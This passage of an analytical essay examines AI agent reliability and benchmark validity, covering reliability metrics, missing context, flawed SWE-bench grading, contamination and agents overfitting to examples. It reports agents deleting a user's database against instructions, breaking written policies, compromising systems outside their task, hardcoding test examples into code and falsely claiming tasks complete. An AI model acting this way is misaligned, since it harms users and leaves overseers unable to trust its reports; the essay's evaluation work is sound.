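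Each agent attempted every task several times under normal conditions. Where they could, the testers set the temperature to zero to reduce randomness in the model's choice of words. Some variation remains even then, because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic and changes in server load.

Next they changed the test conditions. They made one in five tool calls fail at first, mostly with timeouts and server errors. They renamed data fields and changed formats, so that a departure at "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM". They also had GPT-4o rewrite every instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and phrases such as "latest census pls".

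Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public website, lists the current scores. As of late November 2026, the newest model it listed was from May, so it has no results for GPT-6 Astra or the other models behind the latest growth in time horizons. Averaged over both benchmarks, the models' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and their overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

Comparing older and newer models from the same company shows which metrics have changed. The table uses *Provider* (the Princeton University tracker's page on Google's models) and the result pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Google released its two models 11 months apart, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 four months after GPT-5.2.

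| | Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro, GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro, τ-bench | GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.5% → 76.2% | 71.8% → 82.1% | 60.3% → 79.5% |
| Consistency of outcomes | 0.73 → 0.83 | 0.66 → 0.79 | 0.79 → 0.83 |
| Consistency of action order | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.72 → 0.74 | 0.75 → 0.82 |
| Calibration | 0.71 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.73 → 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.75 → 0.72 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.57 → 0.72 |
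| Robustness to rewording | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.79 → 0.84 | 0.87 → 1.00 |
| Compliance with rules | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.88 → 0.94 | 0.95 → 0.94 |
| Overall reliability | 0.78 → 0.82 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.81 → 0.89 |

### What improved and what did not

Compliance has improved most over the two years. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, broke a rule in 64% of its τ-bench runs (a compliance score of 0.359), according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.5 broke one in 6.4%. The most common violation for all models is a wrong charge or refund.

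The rate of high-severity violations can be worked out from the published scores. Rabanser and colleagues describe five runs per task, but the tracker's current τ-bench percentages are only consistent with three, or 78 runs in all. On that basis, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in five runs, with an average severity weight of 0.6. Since the possible weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, one or two of those violations must have been high-severity. GPT-5.2 had four violations, again with one or two of high severity. Claude 3 Haiku had 50, of which between 20 and 30 were high-severity. The rate has fallen greatly, from at least a quarter of runs for Claude 3 Haiku to between 1% and 3% for the two GPT models. But if that lower rate held, an airline with a thousand such conversations a day would still have more than ten high-severity violations a day.

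Rabanser and colleagues also count calibration among the successes, and for some models it is. Claude models have the best-calibrated confidence on both benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.7 is even underconfident on GAIA. For other models, the gain is little evidence of better self-assessment, because accuracy rose towards a stated confidence that hardly changed. When an agent is overconfident throughout, as most are on τ-bench, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus the gap between its calibration score and 1. That average is about 88% for Claude 3 Haiku, 88% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for GPT-5.5.

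Discrimination would be more useful to somebody deciding which results to check, but it has not improved consistently. It rose from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 and fell between the two Gemini models on both benchmarks. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate agent on the tracker, scores 0.57 on GAIA and 0.52 on τ-bench, only slightly better than chance.

Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency improved less than accuracy. Agents tend to choose the same types of action on each run but vary the order, which the group takes as a sign of unstable planning. Small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. The group suggests this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Gemini's outcomes did become more consistent on both benchmarks, however. The τ-bench comparison depends on only a few tasks. Over three runs of each of the 26 tasks, Claude 3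 Haiku had mixed results on seven tasks, GPT-5.2 on six, GPT-5.5 on five, Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten and its successor on six. A change of one or two tasks could easily be chance.

Most agents coped almost perfectly with technical faults, but the test was mild. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. With an initial fault rate of 20%, an agent would see a lasting fault in only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The high scores show that agents can cope with an occasional error message, but they are little evidence of how agents would cope if a booking system were down for an afternoon.

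Rewording caused more failures, particularly on GAIA. In τ-bench only a few sequences of tool calls make sense, which limits the harm from a misunderstanding. On GAIA an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different search and never return to the right one. Some of these failures may have occurred because GPT-4o's paraphrases changed the meaning, since the published procedure discards paraphrases that are too short but mentions no check that the meaning stayed the same.

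### Slower growth or no growth

Rabanser and colleagues report moderate gains in reliability on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton University's page on GPT-5.5, *Agent*, lists an overall score of 0.89 on τ-bench and 0.79 on GAIA.

How far reliability lags depends on how its gains are compared with gains in accuracy. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on τ-bench rose by 19 percentage points and reliability by 0.08, but reliability started at 0.81 and could not have risen by more than 0.19. Relative to the room each had to improve, reliability lagged only slightly, since failures fell by about half and the shortfall in reliability by about two fifths. Robustness, which makes up a third of the overall reliability score, had almost no room to improve because it was high from the start, with Claude 3 Haiku already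 scoring 0.98 on τ-bench.

On GAIA, the lag remains after this change of scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed half as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its shortfall in reliability shrank by less than a fifth. The results can therefore fairly be read as "slower growth on open-ended tasks", but not as a general plateau, which is how Rabanser and colleagues label one of their charts.

The overall score is also less separate from accuracy than the group's argument suggests. Across the 15 agents on the tracker, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is 0.92, where 1 would mean that they rise together perfectly. Nearly all of this comes from predictability, whose correlation with accuracy is 0.93, compared with 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness. Predictability follows accuracy so closely because an agent's Brier score can nearly equal its accuracy. Like the imaginary agent that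 always answers 100%, Gemini 3.5 Flash has Brier scores of 0.80 and 0.82 on the two benchmarks, almost the same as its accuracy. The case for a separate property is therefore much stronger for consistency and robustness than for the overall score.

Different weights would also change the ranking. GPT-5.5 ranks sixth of 15 agents overall, but by consistency alone it would tie for eleventh with the least accurate agent, which fails five out of every six tasks. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of metrics and weights is subjective, and they advise users to look at the metrics that matter for their purpose. That is sensible, but it makes the headline trend less informative.

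Differences in temperature settings also complicate the comparison over time. The testers could not set the temperature to zero for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so they ran these models with their usual settings. Five of the six reasoning models in the study date from 2025 or 2026, so part of the lag in consistency could come from testing newer models with more randomness than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues mention a different problem, that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be in normal use.

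Faulty tasks can also distort the scores. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.56 for predictability on all 50 airline tasks and 0.78 on the 26 sound ones. That difference adds 0.07 to its overall reliability, more than the 0.05 gap between it and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the group removed the faulty tasks, predictability and safety improved for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. The group kept all 165 questions in GAIA, the benchmark where the claim of a lag is strongest. If some of those questions also have wrong answers in the key, they would lower the predictability scores of the best models most.

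### Whether better agents will be reliable anyway

Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection that perfect accuracy would solve the problem, since an agent that never fails is also consistent and has nothing to be overconfident about. But they reply that today's agents are far from 100% accuracy and that researchers will keep writing harder benchmarks.

Their own formula shows how close to perfect an agent would have to be. The average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of their average, so an agent with accuracy a must have

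C_out ≥ (2a − 1)².

The objection is right for work that agents do almost perfectly. At 99% accuracy, consistency cannot be lower than 0.96, so measuring it separately adds little. At 80%, roughly where the best agents on the tracker are, consistency can be anything from 0.36 to 1. Two agents with the same success rate can therefore differ a great deal in consistency on tasks at the edge of their ability, where METR measures its horizons.

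Others might object that reliability in this sense is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless, and an agent that tries different approaches may get around an obstacle that stops a more rigid one. The group replies that users can leave out any metric that conflicts with their aims. It also suggests that companies could require minimum consistency and safety scores before moving an agent from a trial to live work.

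Such thresholds would make sense only if the scores predict problems in live use, and the evidence for this is thin. For each of several known failures, Rabanser and colleagues name a metric that could have given a warning. One was a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice, and they suggest that calibration tests would have exposed its overconfidence. This is plausible, but they chose the metrics after the failures were known and did not run them on the systems involved. They also acknowledge that their two benchmarks, one with 26 tasks, are a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general.

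The Princeton University group tested each benchmark with a single harness and says another could have produced a different reliability profile. Its own audit of the GAIA harness, done for the final version, gives weight to this caution. The researchers found that agents could reach the answers, in many cases by going straight to a website that hosted them, and closed these routes. They also found that the agent had failed every task involving an Excel spreadsheet, whichever model it used, because the harness lacked software needed to open the file.

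## The view that many failures come from the set-up around the model

The missing Excel software in Princeton's GAIA harness lowered every model's score for a reason unrelated to the model's ability. Set-ups often affect scores. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a programming benchmark in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent. In *OfficePrism* (2026), a test of office work, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores in five harnesses was 8.6 percentage points. But *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that a different harness can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score.

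Some people conclude that failure rates understate what current models can do. Besides blaming the harness, they can point out that agents often lack information any employee would have, that people also fail at long tasks, and that users give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. They can also argue that an agent doesn't need to be reliable when somebody can easily check its work.

### Missing context, tools and permissions

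Kwa and colleagues tested agents on real changes to METR's own software. One task was to write simple comments in ten files. METR's staff did it in five minutes, a contractor new to the code took 93 minutes, and the models failed all of about 30 attempts. According to Kwa and colleagues, the contractors often did not know the tools the code relied on. The models knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of a working codebase.

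*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much missing information affects agents' performance. It adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting file permissions or writing a sales report, and removed or blurred the goal, the context or the rules. In the full version of the sales task, the agent learns which data source is authoritative and how to submit the report. The version with missing context leaves out both details. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. The grader always checked the work against the full version, including rules that the agent had not seen.

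| What the agent received | Finished the task | Broke no rule | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| No goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| No context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| No rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The fall from 76.5% to 19.4% is strong evidence that an agent without context can look far less capable than it is. The last row is harder to interpret. It is hard to fault an agent for breaking a rule it was never given, but some of the rules protected things like stored credentials, which a careful employee might leave alone without being told.

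An employee who lacks information can also ask for it. Huang and colleagues did not answer the agents' questions, but they estimated how much answers would have helped by giving each run in which an agent asked a question the average result of the full version. Success would have risen from 19.4% to 29.1% in the version without context, and from zero to 3.2% in the version without rules. These gains are small mainly because the agents seldom asked. In three of the harnesses, they asked in about one run in ten. In the fourth, NullClaw, the same models asked in more than one in four, so the harness also affects how often agents ask.

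*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary details removed or muddled, and gave them a simulated colleague who would answer questions. One database question asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". With all the details supplied, four leading models solved between 86% and 91% of the database tasks at least once in three attempts. When they had to ask for the missing details, the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 39%, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 5%. On the programming tasks, the best model solved about one in ten.

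The test is strict because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking. The simulated colleague also answered only questions aimed at one of the missing details, while a real colleague might volunteer more. Still, an engineer who guesses at a requirement instead of asking about it has made a mistake, and it seems fair to hold an agent to the same standard. When Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions, it solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other. This suggests that poor judgment about when to ask is a fault of the models, but developers can reduce it.

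Missing tools cause failures too. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines assistants that promise what they cannot deliver, such as a reminder tomorrow when they have no way to send one. Adding a scheduling tool cut the failure rate from 32.8% to 14.8%, but the assistants still made some promises they could not keep.

### Comparing agents with people who also fail

METR's time horizon uses the same success rate, usually 50%, for tasks of every length, but human contractors often failed more than half the time on METR's longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on LessWrong, therefore proposes a human-relative time horizon, the longest task length at which an agent is at least as likely to succeed as a person.

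To calculate it, one fits METR's curve to the human attempts as well and finds where the two curves cross. If h and β describe the agent's curve and h_H and β_H the human one, they cross at a task length t* given by

log₂ t* = (β log₂ h − β_H log₂ h_H) / (β − β_H).

For METR's contractors, h_H is 98 minutes and β_H is 0.39. For GPT-5, h is 137 minutes and β is about 0.58, so its chance of success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The curves give these success rates:

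| Task length | METR's contractors | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 67% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 16% |

GPT-5's human-relative horizon is about 4.5 hours, twice its 50% horizon. The human-relative horizon also doubled every 1.9 months over a period in which the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months. It grows faster because the denominator of its formula approaches zero as the model's slope, β, approaches the human slope, β_H. The two curves become nearly parallel, and the point where they cross moves towards infinity. Claude Opus 4.5 had almost reached the human slope, so its human-relative horizon came out at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years.

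The post warns against taking the 800,000-year horizon for Opus 4.5 seriously, and recalculates it for a stronger group of people. If the people had succeeded at half of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the horizon would have been 36 minutes. A measure that can change this much after one plausible correction is not much use for ranking models.

METR's contractors could probably have done better. METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, so Kwa and colleagues expected a human 50% horizon of about eight hours, but they found one of about an hour and a half. They think this figure is artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up and move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

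The post's forecast is less sensitive to the human data. It predicted that agents would overtake METR's contractors at every task length in September 2026. If the comparison is instead with people who succeed at 50% or 80% of the 16-hour tasks, the date moves only to December 2026 or April 2027, respectively. However, these dates come from fitting a curve that reaches infinity on a particular day, and the evidence for that type of curve depends heavily on which models one includes.

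The proposal is right that 50% is an arbitrary standard for "human level". But a company deciding whether to hand over a task also needs to know how much damage a failure would do. When a contractor gives up after an hour, the employer knows the work is unfinished, whereas an agent may confidently hand in a wrong result. METR (2026), in a note by one of the main developers of the time horizon, adds that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes are damaging or hard to detect. Employers often reach such rates with fallible people by adding reviews and second signatures. They could do the same for agents, which supports the view that the set-up matters, but those reviews take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

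### How much freedom users give

The best evidence that people underuse agents comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The company analysed 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, which other companies use to build on its models. It also analysed sessions in Claude Code, where it could follow the work from beginning to end. To protect users' privacy, a Claude model classified the records and nobody at the company read them directly.

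Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn, from when it started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause and that existing models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. It calls this difference a "deployment overhang".

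Users gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have replaced approving each step with watching for trouble, which is still supervision. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it was asking for missing credentials or access 12% of the time and clarifying a vague request 13% of the time. These figures support the argument about missing context and permissions better than they support the claim of an overhang.

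Anthropic also contrasts its longest turns, then about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5, but warns that the two are not directly comparable. The contrast is weak evidence of underuse. METR's figure measures how long the tasks take people, and an agent five times as fast would finish in about an hour. Opus 4.5 also fails half the time on tasks of that length, so users who keep to much shorter tasks may be prudent.

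Results from Anthropic's own staff are more persuasive. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, so more freedom coincided with better results. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the models, the product and the users' skill could all have improved in those months. Showing that users are too cautious would require giving randomly chosen users' agents more freedom and checking whether failures increased. Anthropic's study only observed what users chose to do with one company's models, and nearly half of the API's tool calls were for software engineering, where users can often test the result before relying on it.

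### Retrying until an answer passes a check

The erratic agent described earlier could make up for its failures by trying again, and with a good checker even a much weaker agent can do so. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%.

With a perfect checker, the user almost always gets a correct answer and never has to look at the failures. But the same agent would succeed twice in a row in only 1 in 400 pairs of attempts.

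The result is much worse with a slightly imperfect checker. If the checker accepts every right answer but also a share f of the wrong ones, and the agent succeeds with probability p, then an accepted answer is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If f is 2%, the checker accepts 2% of wrong answers. In 1,000 attempts, an agent that succeeds 5% of the time produces 50 right answers and 950 wrong ones. The checker accepts all 50 right answers and 19 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about 72% of the time. More attempts don't change that share. Reaching 99% would require a checker that accepts only about one in 1,900 wrong answers. A stronger agent doesn't need such a strict checker. If it succeeds half the time, 98% of the answers accepted by the 2% checker are right.

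Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that weak models' wrong answers were also more likely to pass on two programming benchmarks with incomplete tests. No number of retries would therefore let these models match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong model. When wrong answers that passed were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten. The 99.4% figure also applies only if each attempt at that particular task has a 5% chance of success, which would not be true of an agent that gets the same result every time.

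Mathematics comes closest to having a perfect checker. Lean is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of approximate computation, in October 2026, together with a version for Lean. Failed attempts add to the cost of finding such a proof but don't affect whether it is correct. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but that is usually far less work than checking the proof.

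Unit tests check software by running it on chosen examples. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) points out that they are less comprehensive than proof checkers and can pass faulty code or reject correct code. Much other work has no easy check. Anthropic notes that verifying an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. No program can confirm that a diagnosis is right or that a contract will hold up in court, and the same is true of many everyday judgments, such as whether a reply will placate an angry customer.

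### Failures with the information at hand

Supporters of this view also have to explain why agents fail when they already have what they need. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses the term "context miss" for cases where an agent claims that information it has already received is missing, or fails to use it when needed. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) describes agents that changed settings on a user's iPhone without checking where a video was playing. One successful model checked first, found that the video was playing on an Apple TV, and turned on the captions there. In most settings of *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026), about 55 to 65% of Claude Opus 4.5's failures occurred because it did not use a tool it knew it had.

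Unsafe actions are even harder to blame on missing information. Replit's assistant deleted the database against its user's instructions, and GPT-5.5 sometimes broke the airline's rules in τ-bench even though it had the written policy.

A defender of this view can reply that a better harness prevents many such actions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary experiments in which OpenAI measured how often agents compromised computer systems outside their task. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the research set-up was replaced with the harness and instructions of a finished product. This benefits users of that product, but it also means that the same model may be dangerous in a different harness.

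A fair way to decide whether the model or its set-up is at fault is to ask whether a competent person with the same information, tools and permissions would have made the same mistake. By that standard, the Excel failures were the harness's fault, but the model was to blame for deleting the database and for most of the failures in HiL-Bench, where the agents could have asked for what they needed. Counting every missing safeguard as a fault in the set-up would be less fair, because no failure could then count against the model.

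## Whether a passing score means the task was done

All three views of the gap rely on graders' verdicts, which can be wrong in either direction. Let q be the share of tasks that an agent really completes, f the share of bad work that the grader passes, and r the share of good work that it rejects. The agent's score is then

S = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)f.

With a grader that passes 20% of bad work and rejects 10% of good work, three agents would score as follows:

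| Tasks really completed | Score |
|---|---|
| 30% | 41% |
| 60% | 62% |
| 90% | 83% |

The weakest agent's score is too high because the grader accepts some of the agent's many bad submissions. The strongest agent's score is too low because nearly all of its work is good and the grader rejects a tenth of that good work. Progress also looks slower than it is, since a real improvement of 60 percentage points raises the score by only 42. Faulty grading can therefore make AI look worse than it is, and wrongly rejected work matters more as agents improve.

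Even when a benchmark correctly marks a task as done, the score is a poor guide to how the agent will do on new tasks if it succeeded only because the answer was in its training data or because somebody had tuned it to that example.

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

For a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test for programming agents. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of an issue (a bug report or feature request) and the project's code from before the maintainers dealt with it. It has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Some of these tests failed before the maintainers' fix and passed afterwards, while others check that the change breaks nothing else. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older collection and keeping 500.

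In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

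In 49 of these, the tests depended on details that a correct solution did not need. One issue was a request for a diagramming tool to read Python's type hints. The tests required a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for things that were not in the issue, for example because the original fix covered three issues and the task described only one. The last seven had other faults.

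The 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10%. An agent that solved every sound task and none of the 82 would score 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that.

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not explicitly specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had information about the parameter from a later version of the software. This is an example of contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. To find out how common contamination was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about the tasks. A chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the human fix for at least one task.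 Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's identification number.

Contamination distorts scores most when the tests are also faulty. If a test requires a function name that the task never mentions, a model that remembers the name will pass where a good programmer would fail. The 31 near-impossible tasks were worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months. OpenAI did not estimate how much of that rise came from memory, and GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 without remembering the answers. Still, a gain of a few points on this benchmark was no longer good evidence of better programming.

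OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, with 731 public tasks. It later audited that benchmark, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracts the advice. AI agents reviewed the tasks, with a researcher making the final decisions, and this review found 200 broken tasks. Human engineers, five per task, found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. In one broken task, the instructions showed lines of text with one space before a divider, but the hidden tests required two.

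Some of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro raise scores. The engineers judged that incomplete tests, which can pass an unfinished solution, were the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Incomplete tests could explain nearly all of those passes, and memory or lucky guesses could explain the rest.

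OpenAI attributes these faults to both benchmarks taking their tasks from the history of real projects. Maintainers and contributors often settle the details of a change in long discussions that the agent does not see. They write tests to check the change they agreed on, not every other way of solving the problem.

### Graders that pass bad work

Some graders pass an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes such cases and introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers a benchmark's tasks and graders. In τ-bench, some airline customers ask for things that the policy forbids, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that returns empty answers also leaves the database unchanged, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35.2% that GPT-4o scored. A do-nothing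 agent is easy to run, and its score shows how much of other agents' scores might be unearned.

Incomplete programming tests are harder to notice because the code that passes them usually does something sensible. *SWE-ABS* (2026) measured their effect on SWE-bench Verified by adding tests in two steps. A language model first wrote tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. The system then created plausible but wrong solutions that passed the existing tests, and wrote more tests to catch them.

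*SWE-ABS* produced stronger tests for 251 of the 500 tasks. The scores of the top five agents fell by 14.56 percentage points on average, every agent in the top 30 changed rank, and the leader dropped to fifth place. An earlier system for adding tests, UTBoost, lowered the top five agents' scores by only 0.70 points, so the estimate depends heavily on how thoroughly the tests check for mistakes. Extra tests can also reject more correct solutions if they require details found only in the official solution. *SWE-ABS* includes a step to prevent this, but some of the 14.56-point drop may still come from rejecting correct work.

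### Code that passes the tests but that maintainers would reject

Tests check what a program does, but a project's maintainers also care whether other people can read the code and whether it follows the project's conventions. METR (2025) made a first comparison of these two standards that August, using 18 tasks from two large projects. Each task had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent often wrote code that worked but was not ready to use. The study was small and covered one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the code, not the projects' maintainers.

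In a larger study published in March, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written changes. The changes covered 95 tasks and came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewers were not told whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treats a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so an agent whose changes are accepted 34% of the time scores 50%.

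Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. The agents' scores were 24 points lower on average under the maintainers' review than under automatic grading, and 35 points lower without the adjustment. This drop can't be added to the 14.56-point drop from stronger tests, because a maintainer would probably also reject much of the code that would fail the stronger tests.

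The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style and others because they broke other code or did not fix the problem. Poor style is much less serious, since somebody can tidy it up in a few minutes, while a bug may go unnoticed for months. METR stresses that the agents had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the code after a review, and it expects that better prompting could solve many of the problems. The gap also seemed to grow, with maintainers' verdicts improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. METR calls this weak evidence because the result changes with the choice of models.

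METR also looked for good work that the tests had rejected. Its maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes covering 27 issues and found an acceptable one for only one issue. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that more than half of the audited tasks had serious faults, because the two studies measured different things. OpenAI's engineers checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, on tasks chosen because a strong model kept failing them. METR's maintainers judged whether particular failed solutions were correct, and those solutions came from models as old as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Weaker models mostly fail because their code is wrong. The strongest models write wrong code less often, so faulty tests can account for a much larger share of their failures.

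### FrontierCode

FrontierCode is a programming benchmark that tries to grade code as a maintainer would. It comes from Cognition, which sells the programming agent Devin. Cognition says in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and defined what they would accept. The grading combines tests with written criteria, and Cognition reports that its rate of wrongly passed work is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each criterion has a weight, a solution that fails any essential criterion gets zero, and the result is an average over five attempts.

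Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October. Its official solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and its criteria for correctness and design are stricter.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
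| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |

These six models scored within eight points of each other on the old version, but their scores span almost 22 points on the new one. Because Cognition changed the tasks and the grading together, nobody can tell from these figures how much of the drop comes from stricter grading. The highest score since then is probably the 49.1% that Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported for Fable 5.2 in November.

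A FrontierCode score of 49.1% is an average mark, in which a solution that meets the essential criteria but misses some others gets partial credit. It does not mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the solutions. The score is therefore hard to compare directly with METR's acceptance rates, but both studies point to a large gap between passing tests and writing code that a maintainer would want.

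### Agents built to fit the examples

People who can't program increasingly ask programming agents to build other agents for them, such as one that translates scientific papers. They often judge the result by trying a few examples. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable that check is. In ten of its 25 tasks, the programming agent builds an agent from scratch. It gets a written description of what the customer wants and two example cases, which it can use to test its work as it builds. The researchers then freeze the finished agent and run it on six new cases, which also test parts of the description that the examples leave out.

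Eleven of the 50 products scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples by the end of development, but they averaged only 9.9 on the new cases. One of the eleven had the two examples written into its code.

Fitting to the examples is only part of the explanation. The new cases were deliberately broader than the examples, and many of the products didn't work. Of 270 recorded runs on new cases, 157 failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the product crashed or ran out of time.

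Five other tasks isolate the effect better because the researchers drew the examples and the new cases from the same pool. In these tasks, the programming agent had to improve an existing agent's score on a benchmark. The chosen versions gained 13.1 points on the examples but only 1.8 on the new cases, so about 86% of the improvement didn't carry over. Some of this drop is expected, because when a version is chosen for its top score on a small sample, part of its lead will be luck. But luck doesn't explain the worst cases, two products that used keywords to sort tasks into the categories found in the examples. They gained 8.1 and 59.4 points on the examples and lost about 15 points each on the new cases.

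Reading the code gave little warning of which products would fail in use. When a language model graded the source code of the products built from scratch, those that scored zero in use averaged 44.2, and those that scored above zero averaged 45.8. (This leaves out the weakest of the five models, which did badly on both.) The programming agents' own reports were a better guide, but only when the agents admitted partial failure. Wang and colleagues checked 61 final reports against the records and found nine false claims of completion, but no false admission of partial failure.

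The strongest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-5.6 Sol, so GPT-6 might do better. Scores can also vary widely between attempts. On one task, three products that GPT-5.6 Sol built under identical conditions scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. Giving the programming agent more examples did not solve the problem. In a smaller experiment on two tasks, providing two examples instead of none raised scores on new cases by about 30 points, but providing four did not raise them further.

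### Reward hacking

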